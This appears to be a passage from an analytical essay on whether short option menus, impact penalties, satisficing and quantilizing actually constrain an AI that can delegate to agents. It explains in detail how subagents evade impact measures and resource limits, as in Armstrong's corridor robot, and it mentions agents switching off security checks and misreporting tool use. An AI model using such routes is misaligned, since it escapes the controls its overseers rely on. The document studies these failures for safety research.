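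In the payment-software example, deleting the patch and the test plan would shorten the menu without ruling out any outcomes, because the agent could still do both through the delegated option. Deleting the delegated option would rule out nearly all of them.

Measures of an agent's power over its surroundings show the same gap. One of them, *empowerment*, is the largest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry into future states, so a chooser with `k` options has at most log2 `k` bits of it. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, compare empowerment with a measure of their own. For a single choice by a fully rational player, the simplest version is

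`W = log2 Σ_s max_a P(s | a)`

For each outcome `s`, this takes the highest probability that any action `a` gives it, then adds up these probabilities. If every action is deterministic, the sum is the number of reachable outcomes.

Suppose each of eight agents can bring about any of 1,000 outcomes, with no overlap between agents, and everyone knows which outcome each agent would pick. For the chooser, whose only actions are the eight menu items, `W` is 3 bits. For the chooser and agents together, `W` is log2 of 8,000, or about 13 bits. If all eight agents can reach the same 1,000 outcomes, the joint `W` is only about 10 bits, the same as with one agent.

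None of these numbers measures how good the outcomes are. This is why *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) rejects empowerment as a measure of lost control. Empowerment is not linked to any reward, so it cannot measure what people can still attain by their own standards.

### Why a short menu may still help

A choice among eight options carries only 3 bits, so the chooser can exploit the predictor's mistakes only slightly. Suppose the eight options are equally good and their forecasts differ only through errors with a standard deviation of 1. The chooser will pick the option with the highest forecast, which will be too high by 1.4 on average. With a million forecasts to pick from, it would be too high by 4.9 on average.

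*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) studies this kind of choice with text. A language model writes `n` answers, and a program returns the one with the highest score on an imperfect measure. As `n` grows, the true quality of the chosen answer often rises at first and then falls. In one experiment, the researchers took 60,000 answers to a single prompt and reversed the score for the top 5% only. With about 50 or more candidates, a more cautious rule beat taking the highest score by about 10%. Short lists are safer in this setup because the best of 8 falls in the reversed 5% about a third of the time, while the best of 50 does so about 92% of the time. But if the score runs against true quality everywhere, selecting by score does harm even with a menu of two.

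A better-informed predictor can support more selection before the result stops improving, but this limit rises slowly. In the model that Aouad and colleagues use, a scoring system learns from `M` comparisons between pairs of answers, and a fraction `p` of all answers is relevant to the question. Selection beyond about `ln(1 + 2pM)` nats cannot improve the result. When `pM` is 1,000, the limit is 11 bits, well above the chooser's 3 bits. Using all 20 of the executor's bits would require a `pM` of about half a million. Aouad and colleagues tested the formula by training smaller models on up to 300,000 comparisons made by a large model in place of human judges, and it fitted well. The exact figures may not apply to forecasting a year-long project, which is a different task from scoring a paragraph.

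The discussion so far covers only the chooser's 3 bits of selection. The executor adds another 20, and their effect depends on how the agent ranks its plans. If it uses the same predictor as the chooser, all 23 bits of selection act on the predictor's errors. If it instead tracks the target measure directly, the predictor's errors matter less and flaws in the measure matter more. For example, an agent that searches a million ways of getting the software accepted is much more likely to discover that switching off a security check works.

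Gao and colleagues warn that very small but well-aimed changes to a system can alter its behaviour substantially. In the comments on *how to safely use an optimizer*, Gwern gives an example in which a single bit could matter this much. A plan for curing cancer involves a choice between two respectable pieces of software, one of which users often leave badly secured, and an AI that controls only one bit could use it on that choice. The reply was that this is an important bit rather than a random one, and that an AI free to decide where its bit goes has more than one bit of influence. That seems right, and it counts in favour of menus, because the person who writes the menu decides what the chooser's 3 bits are about. But if one of the items is delegation, the writer has put an important bit on the menu, because picking that item starts another 20 bits of search.

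Short menus offer more protection against a predictor that is trying to manipulate its users. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, assume an AI whose goal is to escape confinement and which can influence the world only through its answers. Their *low-bandwidth Oracle* must choose its answers from a fixed list, which can be as short as "yes" and "no". This leaves little room for a persuasive message. They suggest estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and keeping every answer shorter than that.

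The limit applies to one question at a time. Even if a 5-bit answer is safe, two Oracles that each supply half of a 10-bit answer may cooperate, and some of the 1,024 combinations may be dangerous although each half is harmless. Likewise, if a company uses a menu of eight options ten times, the choices add up to 30 bits. The list must also exclude anything that would itself lead to an escape. In one of Armstrong and O'Rourke's examples, the Oracle picks a research project to fund from a list. The project's name is too short to manipulate anyone, but the project itself could be a coarse option that contains a great deal of search.

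*how to safely use an optimizer* proposes to shrink the list of possible outputs at random. Suppose a trillion possible outputs would solve a problem and a thousand of them are dangerous. A random rule that lets through one output in a billion leaves about a thousand solutions, and the chance that any dangerous one survives is at most one in a million. The AI still has about 10 bits of choice among the survivors. This works for complete designs if dangerous ones are rare, which Gwern disputes because ordinary plans so often have security holes. It does little for a menu of delegated options, because each item that survives still contains all the plans its agent could think of.

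### Goals, executors and resources

The length of a menu matters less than what its items have in common. Every item might name the same agent but a different task, or the same task with a different budget. Whoever writes the menu has then decided which goals, executors and resources are available, and the chooser can't change that by searching.

These choices can outweigh the executor's search. Suppose an option's value is the sum of two parts, one that depends on the task and budget and one that depends on the plan, and the chooser can foresee the first. If the first part varies 3.4 times as much between options as the second varies between plans, the chooser's 3 bits are worth 1.4 × 3.4, or about as much as the executor's 20 bits. A ratio that large is easy to believe for a company deciding whether to build payment software or sell the business, but less plausible when the eight items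 are eight ways of describing the same project to the same agent.

Dovetail's *Domain-limited optimization* distinguishes the strength of an optimising system from its domain, the part of the world it steers. It hypothesises that a very strong optimiser could be safe if its domain is narrow. A chess program, for example, can only move the pieces, however much it searches within the game. A menu could limit an agent's domain in the same way, but only if the limit holds while the agent is working. Dovetail presents the hypothesis as speculation and hopes that systems theory will supply the definitions.

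The executor's 20 bits may also do nothing for the target measure. Suppose the executor ranks a million plans by a goal of its own, which has a correlation of 0.5 with the target measure. If both follow bell curves, its top-ranked plan scores about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean on the target measure, instead of 4.9. With a correlation of 0, that plan scores no better on average than one taken at random.

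This limits how strongly the whole system optimizes the target measure, but it does little to protect the people involved. The agent still selects one plan in a million, by a standard that nobody put on the menu. That standard may also be hard to identify. *Risks from Learned Optimization* describes an AI that learns to find doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to look for doors or for red things, and the difference appears only when the doors are blue. A mixture of agents with different goals won't necessarily weaken the optimization either, because the chooser tends to pick the agent whose goal best matches the target measure.

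A goal that matches the target measure can be dangerous too. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study an agent that knows its environment thoroughly and maximises a fixed goal defined only by outcomes. They assume that pursuing a goal unrelated to people's wishes would end far worse than doing nothing. They then prove that the agent brings about a catastrophe unless its goal contains an impractically large amount of information about what people want. A message of `k` bits can convey at most `k` bits of this information, so picking one of eight goals from a menu adds at most 3 bits to what the wording of the goals already conveys.

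Random behaviour is safe in Marklund and colleagues' model. A coding agent that made random changes to a power grid's software would struggle to get even one accepted, so serious harm takes competence. They also show that an agent limited to the right degree can be both safe and useful. This supports restricting the executor's search, which a short menu does not do by itself.

### When the restriction is empty

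A short menu restricts nothing important if one of its options can reach nearly everything the full menu could, and the executor of that option searches using the same target measure as the chooser. The chooser can then pick that option, and the executor will find roughly what the chooser would have found on the full menu.

The first condition is easier to meet than it sounds. Suppose a full menu lists all eight million plans and the expected best is 5.3. If the agent can carry out only a random eighth of them, its expected best is still 4.9. If it can carry out 99%, the loss is about 0.002. Crude cuts to an agent's options therefore barely reduce what it can achieve, so they also do little to protect people. Removing the right plans can have a larger effect, even if there are few of them. For example, taking away access to the pension fund may eliminate only one plan in ten thousand, but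 the eliminated plans could include the one that mattered.

If only the second condition holds, the menu is a real restriction. An agent that is only allowed to reorder the tests can want the software accepted as much as the chooser does, but has few ways to get it accepted. If only the first condition holds, the menu prevents the target measure from being maximised but rules out hardly any outcomes.

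The executor's ability also matters, because a reachable set includes plans that the executor would never think of. An agent with time to compare only eight plans will reach about 1.4, no matter how many plans it is allowed to carry out.

### Bits compared with what?

Every figure in bits depends on a *baseline*, the distribution of outcomes expected if nobody were choosing. In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, one participant imagines a robot that tidies a room. If the room had a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy without the robot, the robot scores 11 bits. If somebody else in the household tidied up half the time, the same work would score 1 bit.

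The choice of baseline can also inflate the measured amount of optimisation. Another participant notes that if the list of possible outcomes includes a vast number of ways to break the laws of physics, anything that leaves the laws intact looks like a superb optimiser. A third thinks that finding the right baseline is "the entire problem". Conjecture's *Abstracting The Hardness of Alignment* (2022) calls the amount of optimisation underdefined, and notes that it may increase merely because somebody describes the possible states in more detail.

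For the menu of eight, the figures of 3 bits for the chooser and 20 bits for the executor assume that the natural baselines are a random pick from the menu and a random pick from the agent's plans. If the baseline were random keystrokes, any working payment system would score many thousands of bits, nearly all of them from what competent programmers take for granted. The 23 bits from the chooser and the executor would be a tiny share of that total.

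Measuring a choice against a baseline also requires deciding who gets credit for the result. One commenter describes two buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Both are equally easy to press, but by Yudkowsky's measure, pressing the first is an enormous amount of optimisation. Similarly, a chooser that picks "delegate" would get credit for everything the agent then found.

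Even with an agreed baseline, bits measure only how outcomes rank, not how far apart they are. The distances in the table come from a bell curve, and other distributions give very different answers. In the payment-software project, for example, a plan either succeeds or fails. If half of all plans would succeed, the best of 8 succeeds 99.6% of the time, and searching through a million plans adds almost nothing. If only one plan in a million would succeed, 8 plans will almost certainly all fail, while an agent that compares 2^20 plans has about a 65% chance of finding one that works.

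## Do limits placed on the chooser also bind the agent it appoints?

Limits placed on the chooser do not necessarily bind the agent it appoints. A company could keep the option "delegate the project to an agent" and restrict the chooser instead, either by subtracting points from options that change too much or by telling the chooser to stop at a result that is good enough. These restrictions may not apply to the agent, just as an employee who needs approval to spend more than $1,000 can pay $900 to a contractor who has no such limit.

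*The subagent problem is really hard* finds that many proposals for controlling AI limit an agent but not its *subagents*, the executors it creates for itself. An AI that may use only a certain number of computer cycles can use them to build a subagent without that limit. An AI confined to a box can stay inside and plan an unconfined copy of itself. Even an AI that lets people switch it off has no reason to switch off its subagents too.

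### Penalties for changing too much

The most detailed work on this problem concerns *impact measures*, which put a number on how much an agent changes the world or its own power over it. Designers subtract that number from the agent's reward, hoping to discourage side effects that nobody thought to list. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, write most of the proposals in one form:

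`reward = task reward − λ × d(current state, baseline state)`

The baseline state is the one that would have resulted if the agent had followed some safe default, usually doing nothing. `d` is the distance between the two states, and `λ` is the weight given to that distance.

The proposals differ in what they count as distance. *Twenty billion questions*, from earlier work by Stuart Armstrong, tracks a huge number of facts about the world and penalises changes in them. *Relative reachability*, which Victoria Krakovna and colleagues developed, penalises an agent for making states unreachable. Smashing a vase costs a lot, because afterwards no action leads to a state with the vase intact. *Attainable utility preservation*, from Alex Turner and colleagues, penalises changes in the agent's ability to achieve a range of other goals. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable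 Oversight*, give its formula:

`penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, a0)|`

`Q_i(s, a)` is the reward the agent could expect on goal `i` if it took action `a` in state `s` and then pursued that goal as well as possible. `a0` is the action of doing nothing. The designers choose these extra goals, which don't have to matter to anyone. If an agent suddenly becomes able to achieve many of them, it has probably gained power. Because the formula uses the absolute value, losing power is penalized too.

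### The robot that does not teleport

Stuart Armstrong's essay series *Subagents and impact measures* looks at how subagents can get around such penalties. One of the essays, *Appendix*, describes a robot in a long corridor. The robot earns its reward when a robot stands on a blue button at the far end. On each turn it can move one square, handle objects in the squares around it, or do nothing. Alcoves along the wall contain teleporters, and a robot that reaches one can jump anywhere from then on, which represents becoming very powerful.

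To keep the robot away from the teleporters, the designers penalise changes in its ability to reach a red button, which it can get to only by teleporting. The robot starts two moves from a teleporter, so it could be on the red button in three turns. If each turn of delay reduces a reward by 10%, that ability is worth 0.9³, or 0.73. One step closer to a teleporter would raise it to 0.81, and one step away would lower it to 0.66. So far, a large enough `λ` makes the penalty work as intended. The robot zigzags down the corridor, staying exactly two moves from a teleporter, and reaches the blue button without gaining any power.

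Now suppose that parts for a second robot lie within reach, and the first robot assembles them without leaving its square. It is still two moves from a teleporter, and walking there is still its quickest way to the red button, so its ability remains 0.73 and it incurs no penalty. It programs the second robot, its subagent, to go to the blue button, switches it on, and does nothing from then on. The formula compares the first robot's action with doing nothing, so the penalty stays at zero. Meanwhile, the subagent walks to the teleporter in two turns and jumps to the blue button in the third.

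The plan saves time whenever building the subagent takes at least four fewer turns than walking to the button. If the walk takes 40 turns and the building takes 10, the reward arrives on turn 13 and is worth 0.25 instead of 0.015. Armstrong notes in a comment that even if the first robot had to stand on the button itself, the subagent could suitably cripple the robot and carry it there.

The first robot must also give up some control. If it could shout "take me to the red button" and the subagent would obey at once, the subagent's powers would count as its own, and the penalty would apply again. In the extreme version of the argument, the subagent shuts the first robot in a box and promises to obey it in circumstances that will never arise. The promise keeps the first robot's measured ability unchanged while the subagent gathers as much power as it likes.

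Armstrong thinks the weakness goes beyond subagents. Because the penalty depends on what an agent could do later, an agent can lower it by restricting its own future actions. A robot that jams its steering so that it can only go straight incurs a smaller penalty for passing close to something forbidden, because it can no longer turn towards it.

### Why the baseline matters

Armstrong compared the three measures on two questions:

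| Measure | Can the agent build a subagent without a penalty? | Does it have an incentive to? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Twenty billion questions | Yes | Generally no |
| Relative reachability | Yes | Depends on the baseline |
| Attainable utility | Probably | Yes |

Under twenty billion questions, a subagent that sits in its box changes nothing the measure tracks, so building it incurs no penalty. But building it doesn't help the first agent avoid the penalty either, because whatever the subagent changes later counts as if the first agent had changed it. Attainable utility, however, refers to one particular agent, so a limit on the first robot's power is a real restriction on that robot but only a mild one on a subagent it cooperates with.

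Whether relative reachability penalizes an agent for its subagent's actions depends on the baseline. The *inaction baseline* is the world in which the agent has done nothing since the start, while the *stepwise inaction baseline* is the world in which it did nothing on its latest turn. Under the stepwise version, an agent can build a subagent, then do nothing and incur no penalty for whatever the subagent destroys. Under the inaction baseline, a vase that the subagent breaks still counts, however much later it happens, because the vase would be intact if the agent had never acted.

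Krakovna replied that the stepwise baseline might be the cause of the whole problem. Krakovna expected attainable utility to avoid the problem as well if it used the inaction baseline, and thought that even twenty billion questions would probably have the problem if it used the stepwise baseline.

Armstrong's fuller analysis in February 2020 supports about half of this. In another grid, the short route to the goal runs past a red button, and the robot is penalized if it comes within eight squares of the button, so it has to take a long detour. A subagent that it does not command can take the short route, because the first robot, waiting at the start, is no closer to the button than before. But the subagent may not roll over the button, since that would change how much of the button's reward the first robot could expect. With a subagent, the penalty therefore prohibits only pressing the button,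 not being able to press it. The part of the penalty that forbids losing power still worked with subagents, which surprised Armstrong.

The inaction baseline also has drawbacks. Lindner and colleagues describe an agent whose task is to rescue a vase from a conveyor belt. The vase breaks in the baseline world, so the agent takes it off the belt, collects the reward, and puts it back. The stepwise baseline removes this incentive, but it also removes the useful incentive to prevent harm that the agent's earlier actions would cause. If an agent leaving to go shopping opens the front door and the wind will knock over a vase, the agent is penalized as soon as it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't reverse the penalty. For an agent driving on a motorway, doing nothing is itself dangerous under either baseline. Lindner and colleagues conclude that the field needs a new baseline.

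### Repairs

The obvious fix is to count the subagent's power as the first agent's, but this requires a definition of a subagent. Armstrong compares a robot whose program takes it past the red button with a boulder that rolls past the button, and asks what it would mean to suppose that either had turned. *The subagent problem is really hard* adds corporations, employees and seduced humans to the cases that are hard to classify. An agent that benefits from having a subagent will look for one that falls just outside the definition.

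One reader thought that simple measures work surprisingly well in simple worlds but that complex worlds would need measures with a lot of local knowledge built in, such as the knowledge people use to decide whether parents are responsible for a vase that their son has broken. Turner disagreed, saying that simple measures had already scaled well to complex environments and that responsibility was a red herring. Turner and two colleagues provided some evidence for this in 2020, when they extended attainable utility to more complex environments. But scaling to a larger environment doesn't show that a measure can withstand an agent that searches for loopholes. Turner did not dismiss the loophole, and in a comment on *Appendix* called the gap between measured and actual power "the primary remaining open challenge in impact measurement".

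Later assessments of scale vary. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) considers impact measures usable only in fairly simple environments such as grid worlds, mainly because they require the state of the world to be observable. Overman and Bayati have since brought the idea closer to ordinary work by replacing the `Q_i` with scores from a group of overseers, which can be smaller AI models. A strong agent proposes some actions, or receives a fixed list of them, and a cautious default is always among the candidates. Each candidate loses points according to how far the overseers' scores for it differ from their scores for the default. After each choice, the weight of the penalty changes:

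`new λ = λ + η × (loss − α)`

Here `loss` is between 0 and 1, `α` is the rate of bad outcomes the user will tolerate, and `η` sets the step size. With `α` at 5%, one bad outcome raises the weight as much as 19 good ones lower it. On a modified set of programming tasks, weak overseers kept a stronger, deliberately hostile agent's rate of bad outcomes close to the chosen rate.

This method partly covers appointed agents, because a loss can count no matter who caused it. If an executor does harm, the chooser becomes more cautious the next time. But somebody has to notice the harm and trace it to the choice. A 5% average also offers little protection if the first failure is irreversible.

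Other researchers have changed what the penalty is meant to achieve. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) assumes that the agent will learn its true objective only after a delay, so it should stay able to complete many plausible objectives until then. By that standard, a subagent that keeps pursuing the old objective is harmful if it interferes with the new one. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) requires every subagent to respect shutdown commands, and bounds the probability that an agent which creates others will violate its safety criteria. In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) designs goals that lead an agent to accept correction and to pass this property on to any new agents it creates. Hudson assumes that the actions that create agents without this property are already known, so the question from the boulder example remains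 open.

Neither Krakovna nor Turner denied that the loophole exists, and the later work narrows it but does not close it. Armstrong hoped attainable utility could be made to work for superintelligent systems, but did not expect it to.

### Choosers that try less hard

Another approach limits how hard the chooser optimises. A *satisficer* accepts any option whose expected utility reaches a threshold. The 2011 essay *Satisficers want to become maximisers* argues that this gives little protection. A maximiser of some utility will produce, on average, at least as much of it as an agent that stops early. So if a satisficer could reach the threshold with its own plan, it could normally also reach it by becoming or building a maximiser, which may be simpler than working out the plan.

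A reader supplied a case in which a satisficer can meet its target only by becoming a maximiser or sending one to play in its place. Sally wants an expected nine paperclips from a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, which she can refuse and take ten instead. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so before the toss the game is worth (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5 to her, which is below her target. A maximiser would take the ten, making the game worth (8 + 10)/2 = 9.

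Other readers objected to the definition because, if Sally's utility stops rising at nine paperclips, a tenth is worth nothing to her and she gains nothing by changing. The essay's author answered that such an agent is already a maximiser, with a bounded utility function. As the author said, this is largely a dispute about words. Both kinds of Sally would accept a maximising helper, because one that makes a million paperclips satisfies them as well as one that stops at nine. The maximising helper may carry on unsupervised after Sally is content.

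A satisficing chooser has the same weakness. In the software project, when the target measure counted only speed and the customer's acceptance, delegation had a forecast of 8.1 and the fixed plan was worth 4. With a threshold of 5, only delegation qualifies, so the chooser has to delegate. With a threshold of 3, both options qualify, and the outcome depends on how the chooser breaks ties. A rule that prefers the option that leaves the least open would select the fixed plan, but then the tie-breaking rule protects the company, and the threshold only allows the fixed plan to qualify.

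MIRI's *New paper* (2015) presents an alternative by Jessica Taylor, a researcher at this non-profit, which Karnofsky had criticised under its earlier name. A *quantilizer* starts from a *base distribution*, which gives each action a probability, such as how likely a person would be to take it. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction `q` of the distribution, and picks at random from that. *when to use quantilization* sets out what this guarantees. No action becomes more than `1/q` times as likely as it was, so for costs that the utility function leaves out,

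`expected cost under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under the base distribution`

A quantilizer that picks from the top 10% of actions multiplies hidden harm by at most 10, and one that picks from the top 1% multiplies it by at most 100.

MIRI points out that delegating to a maximiser may be a good way to satisfice but not a good way to quantilize, if the base distribution gives such delegation a very low probability. Suppose people would hand a project to an unrestricted agent once in 100,000 cases. A quantilizer with `q` = 0.01 would do so at most once in 1,000. But if people would delegate half the time, and delegating has the highest expected utility, a quantilizer with `q` = 0.1 will delegate every time.

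The base distribution therefore has to exclude handing the task to a maximiser, or make it extremely rare, however the action is described. This includes hiring a firm that uses a maximiser and running a downloaded program that starts one. Copying people's current habits will not achieve this, because people now routinely delegate to AI agents. Older habits may mislead too, because if "delegate" used to mean hiring a contractor of ordinary ability, the harm it did then is weak evidence of the harm that delegating to a much stronger agent would do.

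Learning the distribution from a trusted person adds a further difficulty. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) shows that an agent required to stay close to a model of a trusted person's behaviour may still not stay close to the person's actual behaviour. More training data helps only very slowly. If the person would never release an unrestricted agent but the model assigns that a probability of 1 in 1,000, a quantilizer with `q` = 0.01 may do it one time in ten.

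The factors multiply over repeated choices, as they do with short menus. Ten choices in a row, each with a factor of 10, can make a particular sequence of actions 10 billion times as likely.

A short menu can work like a quantilizer. If the author fills its eight places with random draws from the base distribution, the chooser takes any given action with at most eight times its original probability. If one draw in 1,000 is an unrestricted agent, the chance that one appears on the menu is about 0.8%. This bound depends on the draws being random, so it no longer applies if the author picks the eight most promising ideas instead.

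### Who writes the menu

Unlike Armstrong's robot, a chooser with a fixed menu cannot invent a subagent. *tackling the subagent problem preliminary analysis* lists "reducing the AI's output options to a specific set" among the ways to prevent subagents. This works if the menu contains only patches and test plans. But if one of the items is an agent, the chooser can select a subagent that the menu's author has already built.

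An impact penalty on the chooser can then fail much as it did in the corridor. Suppose the company penalises changes in what the chooser could achieve with next month's menu. A fixed plan that uses up the budget loses points because it makes next month's options less useful, but a delegated agent that copies the customer database loses none as long as those options remain about as useful as before. If the company instead penalised differences from a world in which it had chosen nothing, the penalty would cover the copying if the predictor foresaw it.

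The menu does remove one part of Armstrong's argument. The robot found the loophole because it was looking for an easier way to get its reward, and a manager who lists a familiar contractor is usually not looking for a way around the company's rules. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) make a similar distinction about agents made of parts. An agent that wants to save the world may set up a part whose only goal is to make money, and that part may propose profitable plans that would destroy the world. They think such conflicts may be manageable when people design the part or the agent sets it up explicitly, if the designer knows how to hand over a goal reliably. That condition is demanding, since a part that builds stairs should care about stairs for this house without needing the entire goal of building houses, and it should build them instead of convincing everyone else that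 it has.

They are more worried about parts that turn up in a search. A search through a rich enough space may return something that itself searches. The outer search keeps it because it did well in the cases checked, but its goal may differ from the outer search's goal. The goal can then go wrong in two places, in the outer search and in whatever it finds.

A menu written by hand is closer to the first case, but using the predictor to help write it moves it towards the second. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes sampling from a suitably conditioned generative model, a program that produces new examples resembling its data, as a natural way to build a quantilizer. A company could fill its menu this way by asking for plans of the kind that finish on time. If most projects that finish on time were handed to a powerful agent, the model will generate more plans that do the same, and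 all eight descriptions will sound harmless to the menu's author.

The predictor can have this influence even if it writes none of the options. If an author drafts 40 options and keeps the eight with the best forecasts, the predictor is in effect selecting one option in 40, which is 5.3 bits of selection instead of the 3 bits in choosing one of eight. An executor can also become the author. If one option is "have an agent improve our planning process", the agent may write next month's menu unless the company places limits on the agent itself.

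If neither the predictor nor the executor can help write the menu, people have to write it, which is slow, and the author may still not know what an item contains. For example, an item may rely on a contractor who has delivered the company's software for ten years but started handing the work to AI agents last spring.

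## How can a predictor judge an agent whose steps it cannot foresee?

An author may know exactly which agent a menu item names without knowing what that agent will do. Companies often delegate a task because they can't work out the plan in advance. If they could, they would need the agent only to carry it out. The predictor likewise has to rate the item without being able to foresee what the agent will do.

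The standard example is Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers could not predict its next move. If they could, they could have played at least as well themselves by making the same moves. But they could still expect it to win. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* calls this *Vingean uncertainty*. The more confident people are in a chess program's strength, the surer they are of how the game will end and the less sure they are of the next move. The term is named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who once tried to write about a person of greatly amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected the story on the grounds that nobody could write it.

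Suppose you watch Deep Blue play and give each legal move a well-calibrated probability, so that moves you rate at 5% are played about 5% of the time. A second machine then picks its moves at random according to your probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both machines, but you should expect Deep Blue to beat a strong opponent and the random machine to lose. A move you thought unlikely is probably better than you realized if Deep Blue plays it, but probably a blunder if the random machine does.

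A predictor that averages over an option's executions can't rate each plan by what it would normally achieve, because the agent's choice is itself evidence that the plan is good. For example, a complete rewrite of the payment software might normally have a 30% chance of being ready by Friday, but the predictor should assign a higher probability if a strong agent picked that plan after comparing it with a thousand alternatives.

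Vinge's principle applies the same idea to agents that build other agents or change their own code. According to Arbital, whoever approves the successor's design must approve it without knowing exactly what the successor will perceive, what internal state it will be in, or what it will do. They have to rely on general statements, such as "whatever the successor does, it will first have checked that the action serves the goal". Putting a coarse option on a menu is a decision of this kind, since the predictor can use what it knows about the agent's aims, abilities and access but has no list of steps to examine.

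### Why side effects are harder to forecast

A predictor can be confident that an agent will reach its goal and still not know what side effects to expect. Suppose the agent tries plans at random until one gets the software accepted. One plan in 1,000 switches off the security check, and a tenth of those plans get the software accepted. Only one in 10,000 of the other plans gets it accepted. Among a million plans, then, about 100 succeed by switching off the check and about 100 succeed in some other way. The agent is almost certain to succeed, and about half the time it will do so by switching off the check.

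If one in 1,000 of the other plans worked instead, success would still be almost certain, but the agent would switch off the check only about 9% of the time. Forecasting success only requires knowing that enough plans work, but forecasting the side effect requires knowing which kinds of plan work, and the company has hired the agent to find that out. A stronger agent makes success more certain but doesn't show the predictor which kinds of plan work.

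A predictor can still easily forecast or rule out some side effects from what the agent can access. *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) gives the example of a novice playing a strong chess program. The novice cannot imagine everything the program might do on the board, but knows that it won't reach out and knock the board over. Similarly, if the software agent has no way into the pension fund's systems, the predictor can be confident that the fund won't be affected, without knowing anything about the agent's code.

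This confidence depends on knowing every route the agent could take. Yudkowsky notes that even a perfect player of noughts and crosses is predictable only if it cannot act outside the game, for instance by turning its own circuits into a radio and offering a bystander money to punch its opponent. A person in the eleventh century who saw a sketch of an air conditioner would not recognise it as a way to cool a house. Someone who lists an agent's possible routes to the pension fund may likewise leave out one that depends on a fact only the agent knows.

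The predictor can also foresee side effects that help with almost any task. An agent with a tight deadline will probably use all the computing power it is allowed to, whatever its plan. To predict effects that the agent could cause but that aren't generally useful, the predictor needs other evidence of how the agent behaves.

### Running the agent in advance

The most direct evidence comes from running a copy of the agent in a simulated company. A reader of Arbital's page objected that people could predict Deep Blue's moves by working through its program with pen and paper. This is true in principle, but the predictor then repeats the executor's search. With eight delegated options and a million plans for each, it must compare eight million plans, seven million of them for options that the chooser will reject. The predictor also produces the finished plans, so the company could put those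 on the menu in place of the delegated options and have people read them.

The simulated company must also respond as the real one would. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested a limited form of simulation at OpenAI. They took real conversations with an older model, removed the last reply, and had a new model write it instead. They used the rate at which the new model misbehaved to forecast its rate after release. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including deceiving users about tool use.

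Across three releases, the forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with the later rates on a logarithmic scale. Misbehaviour rates often change little from one model to the next, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve. For GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same did about as well overall. Simulation gave the better forecast for eight of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the test environment and the real one.

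Agents make this harder because they may call tools hundreds of times, and each result can depend on files and services outside the conversation. Rebuilding all of these is often impractical, while letting an untested agent loose on the real ones risks the harm that the test is meant to forecast. Williams and colleagues had another model invent the tools' responses, with help from a copy of the code, records of past responses and read-only access to some services. A judging model that compared real and simulated work then mistook the simulated version for the real one 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6% without this help. (Perfect imitation would give 50%.)

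A simulation can still miss rare harms. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues also warn that old conversations may not reveal failures caused by new abilities or tools.

Agents often depart from the plans they declare, so asking an agent for its plan is unreliable, though it would take much less work. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) found that an agent told to plan in a certain way often reacted to whatever it met along the way, and that measuring only its final success did not reveal this. A predictor built on the same model as the agent has no special insight into what the agent will do either. In *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025), researchers asked language models to write a multiple-choice question that they would probably get wrong, and nearly all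 the models wrote factual questions whose answers they clearly knew.

### Extrapolating from a record

An easier approach is to count how often the agent has succeeded or done harm before. In the earlier example, delegation was worth more than the fixed plan if the probability of the harmful shortcut was below about 11.5%. If the agent has completed 25 similar projects without taking the shortcut, the company can be 95% confident that the probability is below this figure, since a higher probability would produce 25 such projects in a row less than 5% of the time. To be equally confident that the agent takes the shortcut less than once in a million projects, the company would need about three million projects without it.

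Both calculations assume that the next project resembles the previous ones, but people often delegate a project because it is new. The agent may also have changed. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) includes a case in which an agent assigns jobs to a partner in several domains, and a software update changes the partner's performance in one of them. An old success in that domain may no longer be good evidence of how the partner will do there, and successes in another domain are no evidence at all. Chu and Huang also note that a partner's success with guidance is weak evidence of how it will do alone.

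Chu and Huang gave seven language models 324 scenarios of this general kind, each with three decisions about whether to rely on, check or help a partner. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made all three decisions correctly in 96.9% of scenarios, and the weakest did so in 56.5%. Some errors came from caution. After a partner succeeded, two models chose a more expensive contract than they needed, and after a failure they chose an even more expensive one.

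So a current model can use a track record almost perfectly, at least when the instructions state how the partner's reliability can change and which evidence carries over, as they do in these scenarios. But a company that delegates its first payment project to an agent with a good record on websites has to guess how much of that record applies.

### Summarising a long action

The predictor could learn what usually happens when the agent acts, without predicting each step. Reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from rewards by trial and error, has a standard way of doing this. *Between MDPs and Semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) extended the idea of an action to include courses of behaviour that last for some time and respond to events, such as picking up an object or going to lunch. The paper called these *options*, but "extended action" is clearer here because "options"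 can also mean the choices on a menu.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, defines an extended action `o` by three components:

`o = (I, π, β)`

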